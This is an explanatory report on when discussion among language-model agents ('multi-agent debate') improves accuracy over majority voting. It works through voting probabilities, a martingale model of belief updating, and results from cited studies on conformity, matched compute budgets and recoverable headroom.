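# When discussion among language model agents improves accuracy

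## Discussion and independent sampling: what is being compared

A language model writes by continuing the text it receives, with some randomness in its choice of words, so it often answers the same question in different ways. The simplest way to use this variation to improve accuracy is to ask the model the question several times and take the most common answer. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2024, first circulated in 2023) proposed showing each copy of the model what the other copies wrote and letting it revise its answer before the count. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), a review, covers 141 studies of this idea. Discussion sometimes improves on voting alone, but it often does no better and sometimes does worse, so this report examines when it helps.

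An *agent* is one running instance of a language model, with its own prompt, its own context (the text it is processing) and sometimes tools. *Discussion* is any procedure in which agents read one another's answers or reasons and may revise their own. Many papers call it "multi-agent debate". A *round* is one pass in which every agent reads the previous answers and responds, and *round 0* is the set of independent answers before any exchange. Papers often count those first answers as a round, so a "two-round" debate usually contains a single exchange. *Independent sampling* means drawing several answers without any exchange and then combining them, usually by *majority vote*, which in this literature means taking the most frequent answer even if it accounts for less than half of the samples. When all the samples come from a single model, the vote is called *self-consistency*.

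*Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (Tillmann, 2025) found that discussions commonly end with a majority vote, a judge's decision, or consensus. In the most common design, every agent reads every other agent's full text, and a vote decides the answer. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* attributes this choice to convention, since hardly any studies have compared it systematically with the alternatives.

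"Debate" also refers to a different procedure, in which two advocates argue for opposite answers before a separate judge. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used judges who had to answer questions about a story they could not see. Debate raised accuracy from 48% to 76% for model judges and from 60% to 88% for human judges. These gains measure what an uninformed judge learns from informed advocates, and are little evidence of whether equally informed peers improve one another's answers.

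### Five agents and one sum

Suppose five agents separately solve 12 + 15 × 4 − 6 × 3. Multiplication comes first, so the answer is 12 + 60 − 18 = 54. Three agents get 54, so the vote returns 54. Of the other two, one works from left to right and gets 306, and the other multiplies correctly but makes a subtraction error and gets 64.

Suppose the agents then discuss their answers. Each agent receives the other four solutions and an instruction to reconsider. The agent that answered 306 redoes the sum, multiplying first as the others did, and gets 54. The agent that answered 64 corrects its mistake. All five now agree, but the vote had already given 54, so the discussion used five more calls to the model without changing the output.

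Discussion can correct the vote when most agents start with a wrong answer. Suppose three agents work from left to right and write 306, one writes 64, and one writes 54, the correct answer. The majority vote is 306. If the three then read the correct solution and recognise the rule they broke, the final vote changes to 54. Agents that began with 54 can also read a fluent wrong solution and abandon the right answer. Over a whole set of questions, the gain from discussion is the number of wrong votes it corrects minus the number of right votes it makes wrong. Counting the individual agents who switched to the right answer will overstate this gain.

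All five agents had the same problem in front of them. Agents that hold different information have an additional reason to talk.

### What a vote achieves in silence

Voting alone can raise accuracy by a surprising amount. Suppose a question has two options and each of five agents picks the right one 60% of the time, independently of the others. The majority is right when three, four or five agents are right:

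- exactly three: 10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² = 0.346
- exactly four: 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 = 0.259
- all five: 0.6⁵ = 0.078

If five agents each answer independently with 60% accuracy, taking a majority vote would raise accuracy to 68.3% without any discussion. Nine such agents would reach 73.3%, and fifteen would reach 78.7%.

Copies of one model do not err fully independently, because they share their training and therefore many of their mistakes. If five agents all give the same answer on half the questions, right 60% of the time, and err independently on the other half with the same accuracy, the majority vote is right 64.1% of the time. That is half the gain that fully independent errors would give. Voting can even reduce accuracy. If each agent is right 90% of the time on an easy half of the questions and 30% of the time on a half that contains some trap, the average agent still scores 60%. The vote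 scores 99.1% on the easy half and 16.3% on the other, for an overall 57.7%, which is worse than a single agent. Adding more voters lowers accuracy on the trap questions further.

Real models seem to show both patterns. When Du and colleagues increased the number of voters from six to fifty, accuracy rose from 75% to 92% on arithmetic but stayed at 67% on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions from many subjects. This would make sense if arithmetic slips are mostly independent and gaps in knowledge are mostly shared, although Du and colleagues do not draw that inference and the samples were small, at 100 questions per task. Discussion does not obviously correct shared errors either. *Remember and Reweight* (2026) selected questions that most agents initially answered wrong. On the economics questions in that set, all three discussion methods it tested with Qwen3-8B, a small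 open model, stayed below 10% accuracy.

### Three baselines

Suppose the five independent agents from the earlier example, which are each right 60% of the time, discuss for one round. This takes ten calls in all, and their final vote is right 70% of the time. Did discussion help?

Discussion gained 10 points over one agent's answer and 1.7 points over a vote among the same five initial answers. The third comparison is at *matched budget*, where both methods get the same number of calls or tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). A vote over ten independent answers, with ties broken by a coin toss, is right 73.3% of the time, so discussion scored 3.3 points lower. A paper could honestly report any of these three numbers for the same experiment.

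The first comparison cannot say much in discussion's favour, because it mixes two things: having several answers, and letting the agents read them. Silent voting already delivers the first. A vote over the initial answers holds those answers fixed, so any difference comes from what happened after round 0. The matched-budget vote asks a more practical question, whether the calls spent on the exchange would have done more good as fresh samples. These two can disagree, as they do in the example, and someone choosing a method for actual use should care mainly about the budget. (A loss to a single answer does tell against discussion, since that is the easiest of the three to beat.)

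A fair comparison gives the vote as many samples as the discussion produces answers. *Remember and Reweight* used three agents over three rounds, counting the initial answers as a round, so its vote received nine samples. The vote became more accurate from three samples to six to nine on every model tested, so using only three would have overstated the benefit of discussion. The paper's own modified form of debate, which adds a memory of past experience and estimates of confidence, was still more accurate on average than the nine-sample vote.

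Another confound is that discussion gives an agent a second attempt at the problem as well as a look at other agents' work, and the second attempt might account for the improvement. The control is to have each agent revise its own answer alone. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) ran this control with teams of ten identical small models and found that solitary revision consistently gave more accuracy for the computation used than peer exchange did. Du and colleagues had earlier run a similar control on an older model, with a vote at the end, and found discussion more accurate than solitary revision, by 81.8% to 76% on arithmetic and 71.1% to 65% on MMLU.

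### The first gains and the first doubts

The original experiments were more careful than their reputation might suggest. Du and colleagues ran three copies of GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT. Each copy solved the problem, received the full solutions of the other two with a request to use them as additional information, and answered again. If the copies still disagreed, the researchers took the majority answer. For the voting baseline, they used six independent agents to match three agents answering twice. The tasks included sums with six random integers, school word problems from GSM8K, and MMLU.

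| Task | One agent | Vote of six | Discussion among three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 67.0% | 75.0% | 81.8% |
| GSM8K | 77.0% | 81.0% | 85.0% |
| MMLU | 63.9% | 67.0% | 71.1% |

The vote accounts for roughly half of each gain over a single agent. The other half is discussion's lead over the vote with the same number of calls, which is the relevant evidence. A four-point lead on 100 problems is only four problems, well within the paper's error margins, but discussion also beat the vote by five and eight points on two further samples of GSM8K, so luck alone is an unlikely explanation. For arithmetic, matching the number of calls also roughly matched the amount of text written, but discussions produced about 25% more text than votes on MMLU and about four times as much on a chess task. Those counts leave out the text that agents read, which discussion increases.

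The lead may have come partly from agents reading one another's reasoning. When they saw only final answers, accuracy on MMLU fell to 63%, below that of a vote without discussion. Some groups also reached the correct answer after every agent had started with a wrong one, which a vote over the first answers could not have done. Asked for 8 + 14 × 15 + 20 − 3 × 26, three agents began with 236, −214 and 210, and all three ended on the correct 160.

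Within months, Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2023) tested several discussion methods and several alternatives on seven question sets with GPT-3.5. Their paper, *Should we be going MAD?* (published at a conference in 2024), concluded that discussion did not reliably beat self-consistency. With each method at its best settings, Du and colleagues' procedure scored 64% against 60% for self-consistency on MedQA, a set of US medical licensing questions, but 73% against 78% on the clinical part of MMLU. Over the seven sets, it led on two, tied on two and trailed on three. One of the two leads, on a set of hard science questions called GPQA, is doubtful because the results table gives self-consistency a best score of 24% and a median of 29%, and a best score cannot be lower than the median. The study also plotted accuracy against cost but did not hold every method to the same budget, so it is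 a looser test than a matched comparison.

The same paper also gives the best reason not to dismiss discussion. Multi-Persona, one of the weakest methods in the study, pairs an agent with a "devil" instructed to disagree, and a judge agent picks the answer. When Smit and colleagues told the devil to agree 90% of the time, the method went from worst to best on MedQA. However, they had chosen the 90% setting using 376 questions from MedQA, so the test was not independent of the tuning. The setting transferred to GPT-4 but not well to Mixtral 8x7B, an open model. On a set of fifty trick arithmetic questions, more disagreement helped instead. Discussion can therefore outperform the other methods after tuning, but the right tuning depends on the questions and the model, which makes the result less useful to someone who has no answer key to tune on.

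Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Bounds of LLM Reasoning*, asked whether discussion had looked good because the single agent it was compared with had a poor prompt. They tested GPT-3.5 on commonsense questions, school mathematics and logical deduction, with and without a worked example in the prompt. Without the example, a single agent averaged 67.4% and three agents in discussion averaged 71.7%. With it, the single agent averaged 75.6% and the discussion 73.9%. Adding the example thus improved the single agent's accuracy by 8.2 points, while adding discussion improved it by 4.3. The discussion's small deficit when the example was included is weak evidence, since two of the three tasks had only 100 questions each. The 4.3-point gain could come from having more answers to choose from, because Wang and colleagues compared discussion only with a single answer and never with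 a vote. In the transcripts, the most common failure they saw was an agent that started with the right answer and gave it up for a wrong consensus.

Studies of newer models still disagree on whether discussion beats independent sampling, though matching compute more closely has narrowed the range of results. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026), a study of small models, discussion beat a single agent by 3.3 points on GSM8K and 6.6 on MMLU. It had no lead on either benchmark over a vote among nine independent samples, and the vote won by 2.3 points on a set of commonsense questions. *PACE* (2026), which gathers compute-matched results from other papers, includes a case in which discussion won. On 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, Llama-3.1-70B scored 64.3% with one answer, 68.7% with a vote over ten samples and 70.0% with discussion. Discussion led the single answer by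 5.7 points and the vote, which used comparable compute, by 1.3.

Averages this close to zero can hide many gains and losses on individual questions. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) found that discussion only slightly beat voting overall, which fits the 2025 claim by Choi and colleagues that voting supplies most of the benefit. But discussion did better than voting on many questions and worse on many others, and these differences largely cancelled out.

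## Why exchanging answers alone does not raise expected accuracy

There is a theoretical reason to expect the gains and losses from discussion to cancel out. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) considers agents that use nothing from a discussion except how many peers gave each answer. It proves that if such agents are identical and all read one another, they are on average no more likely to be right after the discussion than before it.

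### Belief as a set of counts

In this counting model, an agent has a number for each possible answer, and its chance of giving an answer is that answer's share of the total. An agent with a count of 2 for the right answer and 3 for a wrong one is therefore right with probability 0.4. The total determines how easily the agent changes its mind. Counts of 200 and 300 give the same probability, but a few new answers would barely move them. (In full, the agent draws a set of probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to express uncertainty about probabilities, and then draws its answer using those. This imitates the way a language model's answers vary from one attempt to the next.)

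After each round, an agent adds one to an answer's count for every peer that gave that answer. Suppose an agent has counts of 2 for the right answer and 3 for the wrong one, so its belief in the right answer is 2/5 = 0.4. It then reads answers from five peers, each right with probability 0.4. On average, two of the five will be right and three wrong, so the expected counts become 4 and 6. The agent's expected belief in the right answer is still 4/10 = 0.4.

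A single exchange can still change the agent's belief substantially. If all five peers are right, its belief rises to 0.7, and if all five are wrong, it falls to 0.2. Belief rises in 31.7% of exchanges, falls in 33.7%, and doesn't change in the rest. The rises are slightly larger on average, which offsets their lower frequency, so the average belief remains exactly 0.4.

A sequence like this is called a *martingale*. Given everything that has happened so far, its expected next value equals its present value, as with a gambler's money over a series of fair bets. Since this holds at every round, adding rounds does not change the expectation. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) likens the update to Pólya's urn, in which someone draws a coloured ball and returns it with another of the same colour. Early draws can leave the urn mostly red or mostly blue, but on average the share of red stays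 where it began.

The theorem requires an agent's belief to equal the average belief of the agents it reads. (In Choi and colleagues' setup, an agent also reads its own previous answer.) Copies of one language model that all read one another meet this condition because they start with the same counts and add the same answers.

When the condition fails, an agent's belief tends to move towards the average belief of the agents it reads. If its counts total S, its belief in the right answer is p, and it reads n answers from agents whose average belief is q, then its expected new belief is (S × p + n × q) / (S + n). Suppose five agents each have counts totalling 10, and each reads all five answers, including its own. One agent has a belief of 0.8 in the right answer and the other four have 0.3, so on average two of the five answers will be right. The strong agent's expected belief falls to (8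 + 2)/15 = 0.67, and each weak agent's rises to (3 + 2)/15 = 0.33, so the group's expected average is still 0.4. Choi and colleagues proved that this average stays constant whenever all agents read one another and their counts have equal totals. If the strong agent's total were larger, its belief would fall less and the average would rise. Later sections discuss this and other cases the theorem does not cover.

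### The average agent and the final vote

The theorem is about the average agent, but a discussion usually ends in a vote. Take again the five independent agents that are each right 60% of the time and whose vote is right 68.3% of the time. Suppose discussion makes them unanimous without changing the average agent's accuracy. Then all five are right together on 60% of questions, so the vote's accuracy falls from 68.3% to 60%.

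Suppose instead that every agent adopts the initial majority's answer. The accuracy of the majority vote stays at 68.3%, while the average agent's accuracy rises from 60% to 68.3%. A study that measured individual agents' accuracy would report a gain of 8.3 percentage points, even though the discussion never changed the group's answer.

An average accuracy of 60% is compatible with very different accuracies for the vote. If exactly three of the five agents were right on every question, the vote would always be right. If all five were right on a third of the questions and only two on the rest, the average would still be 60%, but the vote would be right on only a third of the questions. The theorem alone therefore does not rule out the possibility that discussion improves the vote.

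However, the counting model predicts a small loss in the vote's accuracy in the example. If each of the five agents starts with counts of 3 for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one, each is right 60% of the time. After they all read one another's answers once, the vote on their new answers is right 66.7% of the time, averaged over every possible first round, down from 68.3%. Each agent is still right 60% of the time, but all five have added the same answers to their counts, so a first round of mostly wrong answers makes all of them more likely to be wrong.

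*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) argues that discussion may change how answers vary and how strongly they correlate without raising expected correctness. It also compares the theorem with a 2025 proof by Hu and colleagues that discussion can beat the initial vote under different assumptions. The two proofs do not contradict each other, and which one applies depends on which assumptions describe real agents.

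### Five agents on seven benchmarks

Choi and colleagues tested groups of five agents on seven question sets, using two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They compared a vote on the agents' initial answers with three kinds of discussion. Agents read all the others' responses in the first kind and only some of them in the second, while in the third a single agent combined the responses. Each kind ran for two, three or five rounds after the initial answers. With Qwen, the vote averaged 76.9%, while the best discussion, two rounds in which agents read all the others' responses, averaged 73.8%. With Llama, the vote averaged 72.4% and the best discussion 69.9%. The comparison favoured discussion, since the vote used five answers per question and two full rounds of discussion produced fifteen.

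The table gives the results for Qwen. The task in HellaSwag is to choose the most likely continuation of a passage, and in HH-RLHF it is to choose which of two texts is more helpful or less harmful.

| Question set | One agent | Average agent after one exchange | Vote without discussion | Vote after two full rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 81.4% | 54.0% | 99.0% | 76.0% |
| GSM8K | 87.1% | 77.4% | 94.0% | 88.7% |
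| Professional medicine | 78.7% | 80.2% | 79.4% | 80.5% |
| Formal logic | 49.1% | 49.4% | 54.0% | 55.6% |
| HellaSwag | 78.8% | 79.0% | 80.3% | 80.3% |
| CommonsenseQA | 81.5% | 82.3% | 83.0% | 85.7% |
| HH-RLHF | 47.7% | 46.1% | 48.7% | 49.7% |

The vote's lead comes entirely from the two mathematical sets. On the other five, discussion is level or slightly ahead, and with only arithmetic left out, discussion averages 73.4% and the vote 73.2%. On the professional medicine questions, all nine versions of discussion beat the vote, but only by three to six questions out of 272. That result did not hold with Llama, where the vote scored 82.0% on the same questions and the best discussion 80.2%. The vote's lead was also broader with Llama, where it beat the best discussion on six of the seven sets.

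Choi and colleagues present the average agent's accuracy as flat from round to round, as the theorem predicts. It is roughly flat on most of the datasets, but their plots begin after the first exchange. Compared with a single agent's accuracy, accuracy after that exchange was 27 points lower on arithmetic and 10 points lower on GSM8K. Llama's agents lost about 10 and 8 points on the same two datasets. A martingale has no tendency to fall, so the theorem cannot explain these losses. The theorem fits the results for knowledge and commonsense questions fairly well, but it overestimates accuracy after discussion on mathematics, where something in the exchange did harm.

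Some differences in measured accuracy between discussion and voting come from how researchers extract final answers from the agents' text. When Choi and colleagues scored GSM8K with Du and colleagues' extraction method, discussion was more accurate than voting, 75.3% to 67.0%. When they told agents to write the final answer in a fixed format, voting was more accurate, 94.0% to 88.7%. The older method had marked many correct answers wrong because it failed to find them in the text. Choi and colleagues suggest that such errors may account for part of the gains that earlier papers credited to discussion.

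The vote and the best discussion were closer in accuracy with larger models. With Qwen2.5-32B, the vote scored 94.3% on GSM8K and the best discussion scored 94.0%, and the two tied on HellaSwag. With three GPT-4 agents, they differed by at most about a point on each of four question sets. These models had less room to improve, so the experiments provide little evidence about questions on which strong models often disagree.

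The paper also tests an idealised variant in which an agent that gives the right answer keeps it for all later rounds. This raised Qwen's average after five rounds from about 71% to 82.9%, six points above the vote. The variant is unusable in practice because it requires the answer key. Choi and colleagues offer it as an upper bound on what discussion could achieve if agents never abandoned a right answer.

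The variant that locks in right answers is hard to interpret even as an upper bound, because it also locks in lucky guesses. An agent that guesses between two options, and guesses again if wrong, will be right 75% of the time after two tries without learning anything. The Qwen agents did about as well as a coin toss on HH-RLHF, and locking in right answers lifted the vote there to as much as 66%. A fairer test would also lock in right answers for agents revising alone, which would separate the effect of discussion from that of extra tries. The paper says that the variant always beats the vote by a large margin, but on arithmetic it reached at most 94% against the vote's 99%. The variant can still lose because two agents locked into the right answer are outvoted by three that settle on the same wrong one.

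Choi and colleagues also tried two versions that need no answer key. In one, an agent keeps its answer if it matches the previous round's majority. In the other, an agent adopts the majority answer 30% of the time. Both averaged about 76% accuracy after two full rounds, better than ordinary discussion and just short of the vote. This is roughly what one would expect, since both versions tie the discussion more closely to the vote.

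### Revising with peers, alone, or with irrelevant text

Choi and colleagues did not include agents revising alone as a control, but *The Cost of Consensus* did. Its teams of ten agents answered and then revised twice. In the discussion condition, each agent read the reasoning of its nine peers. In another condition, each agent instead read peers' reasoning about unrelated problems. Every condition ended with a vote. The questions came from GSM-Hard, which replaces the numbers in GSM8K problems with large and unusual ones, and from a set of difficult MMLU subjects.

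On 1,017 GSM-Hard problems, Qwen2.5-7B scored 58.8% with discussion, 61.0% with solitary revision and 63.2% with irrelevant text. Discussion scored below solitary revision for all three models on both question sets, although the differences for Llama were not statistically significant. It also scored below irrelevant text in five of the six comparisons. The irrelevant text was coherent reasoning about other problems, so it may have reminded agents of useful methods. But if reading relevant peer responses helped in itself, discussion should have scored higher than irrelevant text.

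The individual agents tell a different story from the votes.

| Model and question set | Average agent, discussion | Average agent, alone | Vote, discussion | Vote, alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, GSM-Hard | 56.1% | 54.0% | 58.8% | 61.0% |
| Llama, GSM-Hard | 36.9% | 32.2% | 39.3% | 41.0% |
| Ministral, GSM-Hard | 14.4% | 37.3% | 20.7% | 48.3% |
| Qwen, MMLU subjects | 59.9% | 62.2% | 60.7% | 66.7% |
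| Llama, MMLU subjects | 43.8% | 42.4% | 45.0% | 47.7% |
| Ministral, MMLU subjects | 59.0% | 63.5% | 62.0% | 65.3% |

In three of the six rows, discussion made individual agents more accurate but their vote less accurate. For Qwen on GSM-Hard, voting added 7.0 points to the average agent's accuracy after solitary revision but only 2.7 after discussion. As in the five-agent example, a vote corrects fewer errors when agents agree more. On average, 83.5% of Qwen's agents gave their team's most common answer after discussion, compared with 73.0% after solitary revision.

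Discussion also used two to three times as many tokens as solitary revision. On the MMLU subjects, a single Qwen agent told to work carefully and check its answer scored 66.7% using 619 tokens, while ten agents in discussion scored 60.7% using 17,401. The single agent had a different prompt, so this is not a clean comparison. For Ministral, the measured effect of discussion depended on the limit on answer length. With a shorter limit, discussion appeared to lower its accuracy on the MMLU subjects by 26.3 points, mostly because its agents reached the limit before stating an answer. With a longer limit, the drop was 3.3 points.

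*Who Convinced Whom* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) found that discussion brought a small gain in accuracy but more shared mistakes. It ran three agents with each of three open models on questions of knowledge, values and safety. Discussion beat an equal-compute vote by about one point for two of the models and by a smaller, inconclusive margin for the third. But the share of questions on which all three agents gave the same wrong answer was 3.1 to 7.4 points higher than when the agents revised alone. By the paper's measure of independence, three agents in a long discussion were worth little more than one independent opinion. If users treat unanimity as a sign that an answer is safe, this loss of independence matters more than the one-point gain.

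More rounds do not seem to help. In *Voting or Consensus*, Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025) had three Llama 3 8B agents talk for between one and ten rounds before voting on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps to answer. Accuracy tended to fall slightly as rounds increased, apart from an unexplained jump at the tenth. It tended to rise slightly as the number of agents increased from one to ten, with three rounds each time. Both trends are weak and come from one question set, but Choi and colleagues also found a decline with more rounds. Qwen's average in full discussion fell from 73.8% after two rounds to 70.5% after five.

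Kaesberg and colleagues got a larger effect by restricting the conversation. In their standard setup, the agents spoke in turn, and the later ones often just improved on the first agent's answer. Accuracy rose by 7.4 points when every agent instead drafted its own answer and then saw only the solutions from the previous turn. The standard setup seems to have lost accuracy largely because the agents did not first answer independently.

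### Do agents only count answers?

The counting model is too simple because real agents read their peers' reasoning as well as their answers. Batra and colleagues removed either the answer or the reasoning from the peer messages that agents saw, and found that the reasoning had more influence, although the balance differed between models. Identical text also had a different effect depending on whether the researchers attributed it to the agent itself or to a peer. But removing the answers lowered accuracy in Kaesberg and colleagues' experiments, where agents that shared only their reasoning averaged 51.9% on StrategyQA, against 58.3% in ordinary discussion.

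If agents only counted answers, their peers could also sway them towards implausible ones. Ten extra votes would raise an answer's probability most when the agent had thought it unlikely, because it would have more room to rise. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found the reverse in current models choosing words for sentences. Ten peers moved the models' choices by 30 points towards a word that was close to plausible, by 24 points towards a moderately plausible one, and not at all towards an implausible one. The agents evidently weighed what their peers proposed, at least enough to reject implausible words.

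Influence also does not grow in proportion to the number of peers. *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure* (2025) found an S-shaped curve: an agent's chance of changing its position climbs steeply once enough peers oppose it, then levels off. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Qwen's agents gave their peers' most common answer on GSM-Hard 69.4% of the time after reading two peers and 73.4% after reading nine. Agents that follow majorities this readily resemble those in the earlier example, which all adopt the initial majority. In that example, average accuracy rises from 60% to 68.3% when each agent starts at 60% and falls from 40% to 31.7% when each starts at 40%, but the group does no better than its initial vote in either case.

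Whether a model adopts its peers' answer can also depend on who the peers are. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) tested 12 open models by showing them a wrong answer backed by seven unanimous peers. The models switched to it 13.3% of the time when the peers had no label, 16.4% when the peers were in the model's own, arbitrarily assigned colour group, and 4.2% when they were in the other group. Asking the models to reason before answering halved the unlabelled rate to 6.7% and removed most of the difference between groups. Most discussions ask for reasoning, so labels probably matter less in them than these figures suggest.

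The timing of the changes fits the counting model better. Batra and colleagues made agents answer immediately after reading their peers' messages, before writing any reasoning. Among the agents that later changed their answers, between 48.5% and 65.4%, depending on the model, already gave the answer they would later argue for. The range for agents revising alone was 12.6% to 35.4%. An agent might assess an argument while reading it, but in many cases the written reasoning came after the decision. A transcript in which an agent appears to check a peer's argument and accept it is therefore weak evidence that the checking changed its answer.

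The theorem also assumes a fixed list of possible answers. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) points out that creative writing has no such list, so discussion could improve its quality without contradicting the theorem. Choi and colleagues argue that their model extends to open-ended tasks if similar responses are grouped. They tested this on summaries of 30 news articles, where a standard score for word overlap with a reference summary rose only from 26.9 to 28.3 over three rounds. That is too few articles to settle whether the model extends to open-ended tasks.

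So agents do more than count, but this need not make them more accurate. An agent swayed by a fluent argument, a familiar label or a large majority also departs from the counting model, and it could become less accurate. Average accuracy rises if agents show *truth-sensitive revision*, meaning that they move to a right answer more readily than to a wrong one with equal support. Instructions alone do not seem to produce this. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) measured how often models kept a right answer when all their peers were wrong, and how often they accepted a correction when all their peers were right. Prompts that made models better at keeping right answers made them worse at accepting corrections. An agent that has only its own answer and its peers' answers can favour one or the other, but it cannot tell when each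 is more likely to be right.

In two extensions of the counting model, agents use more than their peers' answers. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* gives more weight to confident peers, and *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) adds the agent's private critique of what it has read. In both, belief in the right answer rises on average if the confidence or the critique tends to favor that answer.

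## A correct answer that the vote discards

Discussion can beat a majority vote only on questions that the vote gets wrong. Sometimes the vote is wrong even though one agent had the right answer, as when three agents write 306, one writes 64 and one writes the correct 54. *When Debate Helps* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls the share of questions where this happens *recoverable headroom*. Discussion helps on these questions if the other agents recognise the right answer.

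Before the agents talk, the initial vote may be right (a share V of questions), it may be wrong while some agent is right (the headroom, H), or every agent may be wrong (N). Discussion then recovers a fraction R of the outvoted right answers, finds the right answer on a fraction I of the questions where nobody had it, and loses a fraction L of the right majorities. Its gain over the vote is exactly

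gain = H × R + N × I − V × L

Suppose that out of 100 questions the vote is right on 70, an outvoted agent is right on 14, and no agent is right on 16. Discussion recovers 40% of the outvoted answers, finds 5% of the missing ones and loses 4% of the right majorities:

- recovered: 14 × 0.40 = 5.6
- newly found: 16 × 0.05 = 0.8
- lost: 70 × 0.04 = 2.8

Discussion gains 5.6 + 0.8 − 2.8 = 3.6 questions over the vote. If it instead overturned 10% of the correct majorities, it would lose 7 questions there and end 0.6 questions behind the vote.

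Losses have a large effect because the vote is usually right. In this example, a one-point rise in the loss rate cancels a five-point rise in the recovery rate, and the imbalance grows as the vote becomes more accurate. If the vote were right on 90 of 100 questions, with 6 outvoted right answers and 4 missing ones, discussion at the original rates would recover 2.4 of the outvoted answers and 0.2 of the missing ones but lose 3.6 that the vote had right, a net loss of one question.

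The equation holds by definition for any kind of discussion. It compares discussion with a vote over the same initial answers, not with a vote given the same budget as the discussion.

### Four agents against a vote of twenty

Zhao and colleagues tested two small open models, Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3-7B. Four agents first answered each question independently. In each round of discussion, every agent read its own previous response and shortened versions of the other three, checked its answer against theirs, and answered again. The study mainly compared the majority answer after three rounds of discussion, by which point the four agents had written 16 answers, with a vote over 20 independent samples. The 1,685 test questions came from two mathematics sets, AMC12 (an American school competition) and MATH500, and from GPQA and five subjects of MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU.

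They also built groups from altered copies of each model. They made hundreds of variants with slightly different strengths by adding small random changes to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. One method picked the four most accurate variants. Another used an answer key to pick variants that solved training questions the rest of the group missed. A third was similar, but instead of using a key, it gave more credit to answers that more variants agreed on.

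The paper averages accuracy over eight columns, so a 60-question MMLU-Redux subject counts as much as the 739 questions of AMC12. The table also gives accuracy with every question weighted equally, calculated from the paper's percentages.

| Method | Qwen, average of columns | Qwen, all questions | OLMo, average of columns | OLMo, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote of 20, one model | 71.6% | 78.6% | 58.2% | 70.3% |
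| Discussion, one model | 74.8% | 80.6% | 60.1% | 70.7% |
| Discussion, variants picked without a key | 76.2% | 80.8% | 61.5% | 69.7% |
| Vote of 20, variants | 75.5% | 79.6% | 60.7% | 70.7% |
| Discussion, four most accurate variants | 76.5% | 80.7% | 62.1% | 70.5% |
| Discussion, variants picked with a key | 77.0% | 81.1% | 62.6% | 70.4% |

Ordinary discussion beat the vote by 3.2 points with Qwen and 1.9 with OLMo on the paper's average. Counting every question equally shrinks these leads to 2.0 and 0.5. Most of the difference for Qwen comes from one subject, morality, where discussion scored 50% and the vote 30%. The same method averaged 67.7% on that subject in five later runs, which varied far too little to explain the gap from the original score, so that score is a poor basis for comparison. With OLMo, the variants picked without an answer key lead the vote by 3.3 points on one average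 and trail it by 0.5 on the other.

For Qwen, discussion still did better than voting. A vote over the four initial answers got 1,315 questions right. A vote over 20 samples got only 10 more, while three rounds of discussion got 43 more. Voting had almost stopped improving with extra samples, which made it easier for discussion to beat. The comparison leaves out the extra reading that discussion requires.

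The five later runs compared only the kinds of discussion. Groups picked for complementary strengths beat ordinary discussion by 1.0 to 2.0 points, averaged across the columns. Those runs did not include the 20-sample vote, so discussion's lead over that vote was measured in only one run.

### Where the headroom was

With Qwen, the gains were largest on the question sets with the most room for improvement. These figures are for ordinary discussion over five rounds, with a judge breaking any ties at the end. OlympiadBench is another set of competition problems.

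| Question set | Initial vote | Some agent right | Headroom | After discussion | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 91.3% | 93.3% | 2.0 | 91.3% | 0.0 |
| OlympiadBench | 80.4% | 83.5% | 3.2 | 81.2% | +0.8 |
| AMC12 | 91.1% | 94.3% | 3.2 | 93.0% | +1.9 |
| GPQA | 47.1% | 67.6% | 20.5 | 51.7% | +4.6 |
| MMLU-Redux | 68.3% | 76.3% | 8.0 | 72.3% | +4.0 |

Across 20 combinations of question set and group, headroom and gain had a correlation of 0.77. Part of this correlation arises because both are calculated by subtracting the initial vote's accuracy, so both look larger when that accuracy is low by chance.

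GPQA's headroom is also less promising because some of the outvoted right answers were probably lucky guesses, with no sound reasoning for other agents to recognise. Its questions have four options, so four agents guessing at random would include a right answer 68% of the time, about the same as the 67.6% in the table. Qwen's agents were not simply guessing, since their vote was right 47% of the time. Headroom on open-answer mathematics is smaller but more likely to reflect a real solution.

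Averaged over the five question sets, the four kinds of group reached the right answer in 41% to 53% of cases where it had been outvoted, and in 7% to 10% of cases where no agent had given it. They lost the right answer in 4.5% to 6.0% of cases where the majority had started with it. The example of 100 questions is therefore fairly realistic.

A group that gains more from discussion is not always more accurate afterward. Zhao and colleagues used AMC12 to pick groups of Qwen variants, then tested them on 300 MMLU-Redux questions. In the group picked without an answer key, the initial vote was right on 217 questions and discarded a right answer on 35 others. Discussion recovered 16 of those 35 answers and produced 2 right answers that no member had given at first, but it also overturned 6 right majorities, bringing the total to 229. In the group picked with a key, discussion recovered 12 right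 answers, produced 1 new one and overturned 9 right majorities, raising the total from 226 to 230. This group gained a third as much from discussion but finished one question ahead because its initial vote was more accurate.

### The same judge before and after discussion

When the final vote tied, Zhao and colleagues had a judge read the candidate solutions and choose. To check whether the judge was responsible for the gains, they applied the same procedure to the answers from every round, including the initial ones. Averaged over the five question sets and four kinds of group, the accuracy of the initial vote was 76.09% without the judge and 76.45% with it. With the judge, accuracy was 78.52% after three rounds of discussion and 78.22% after five.

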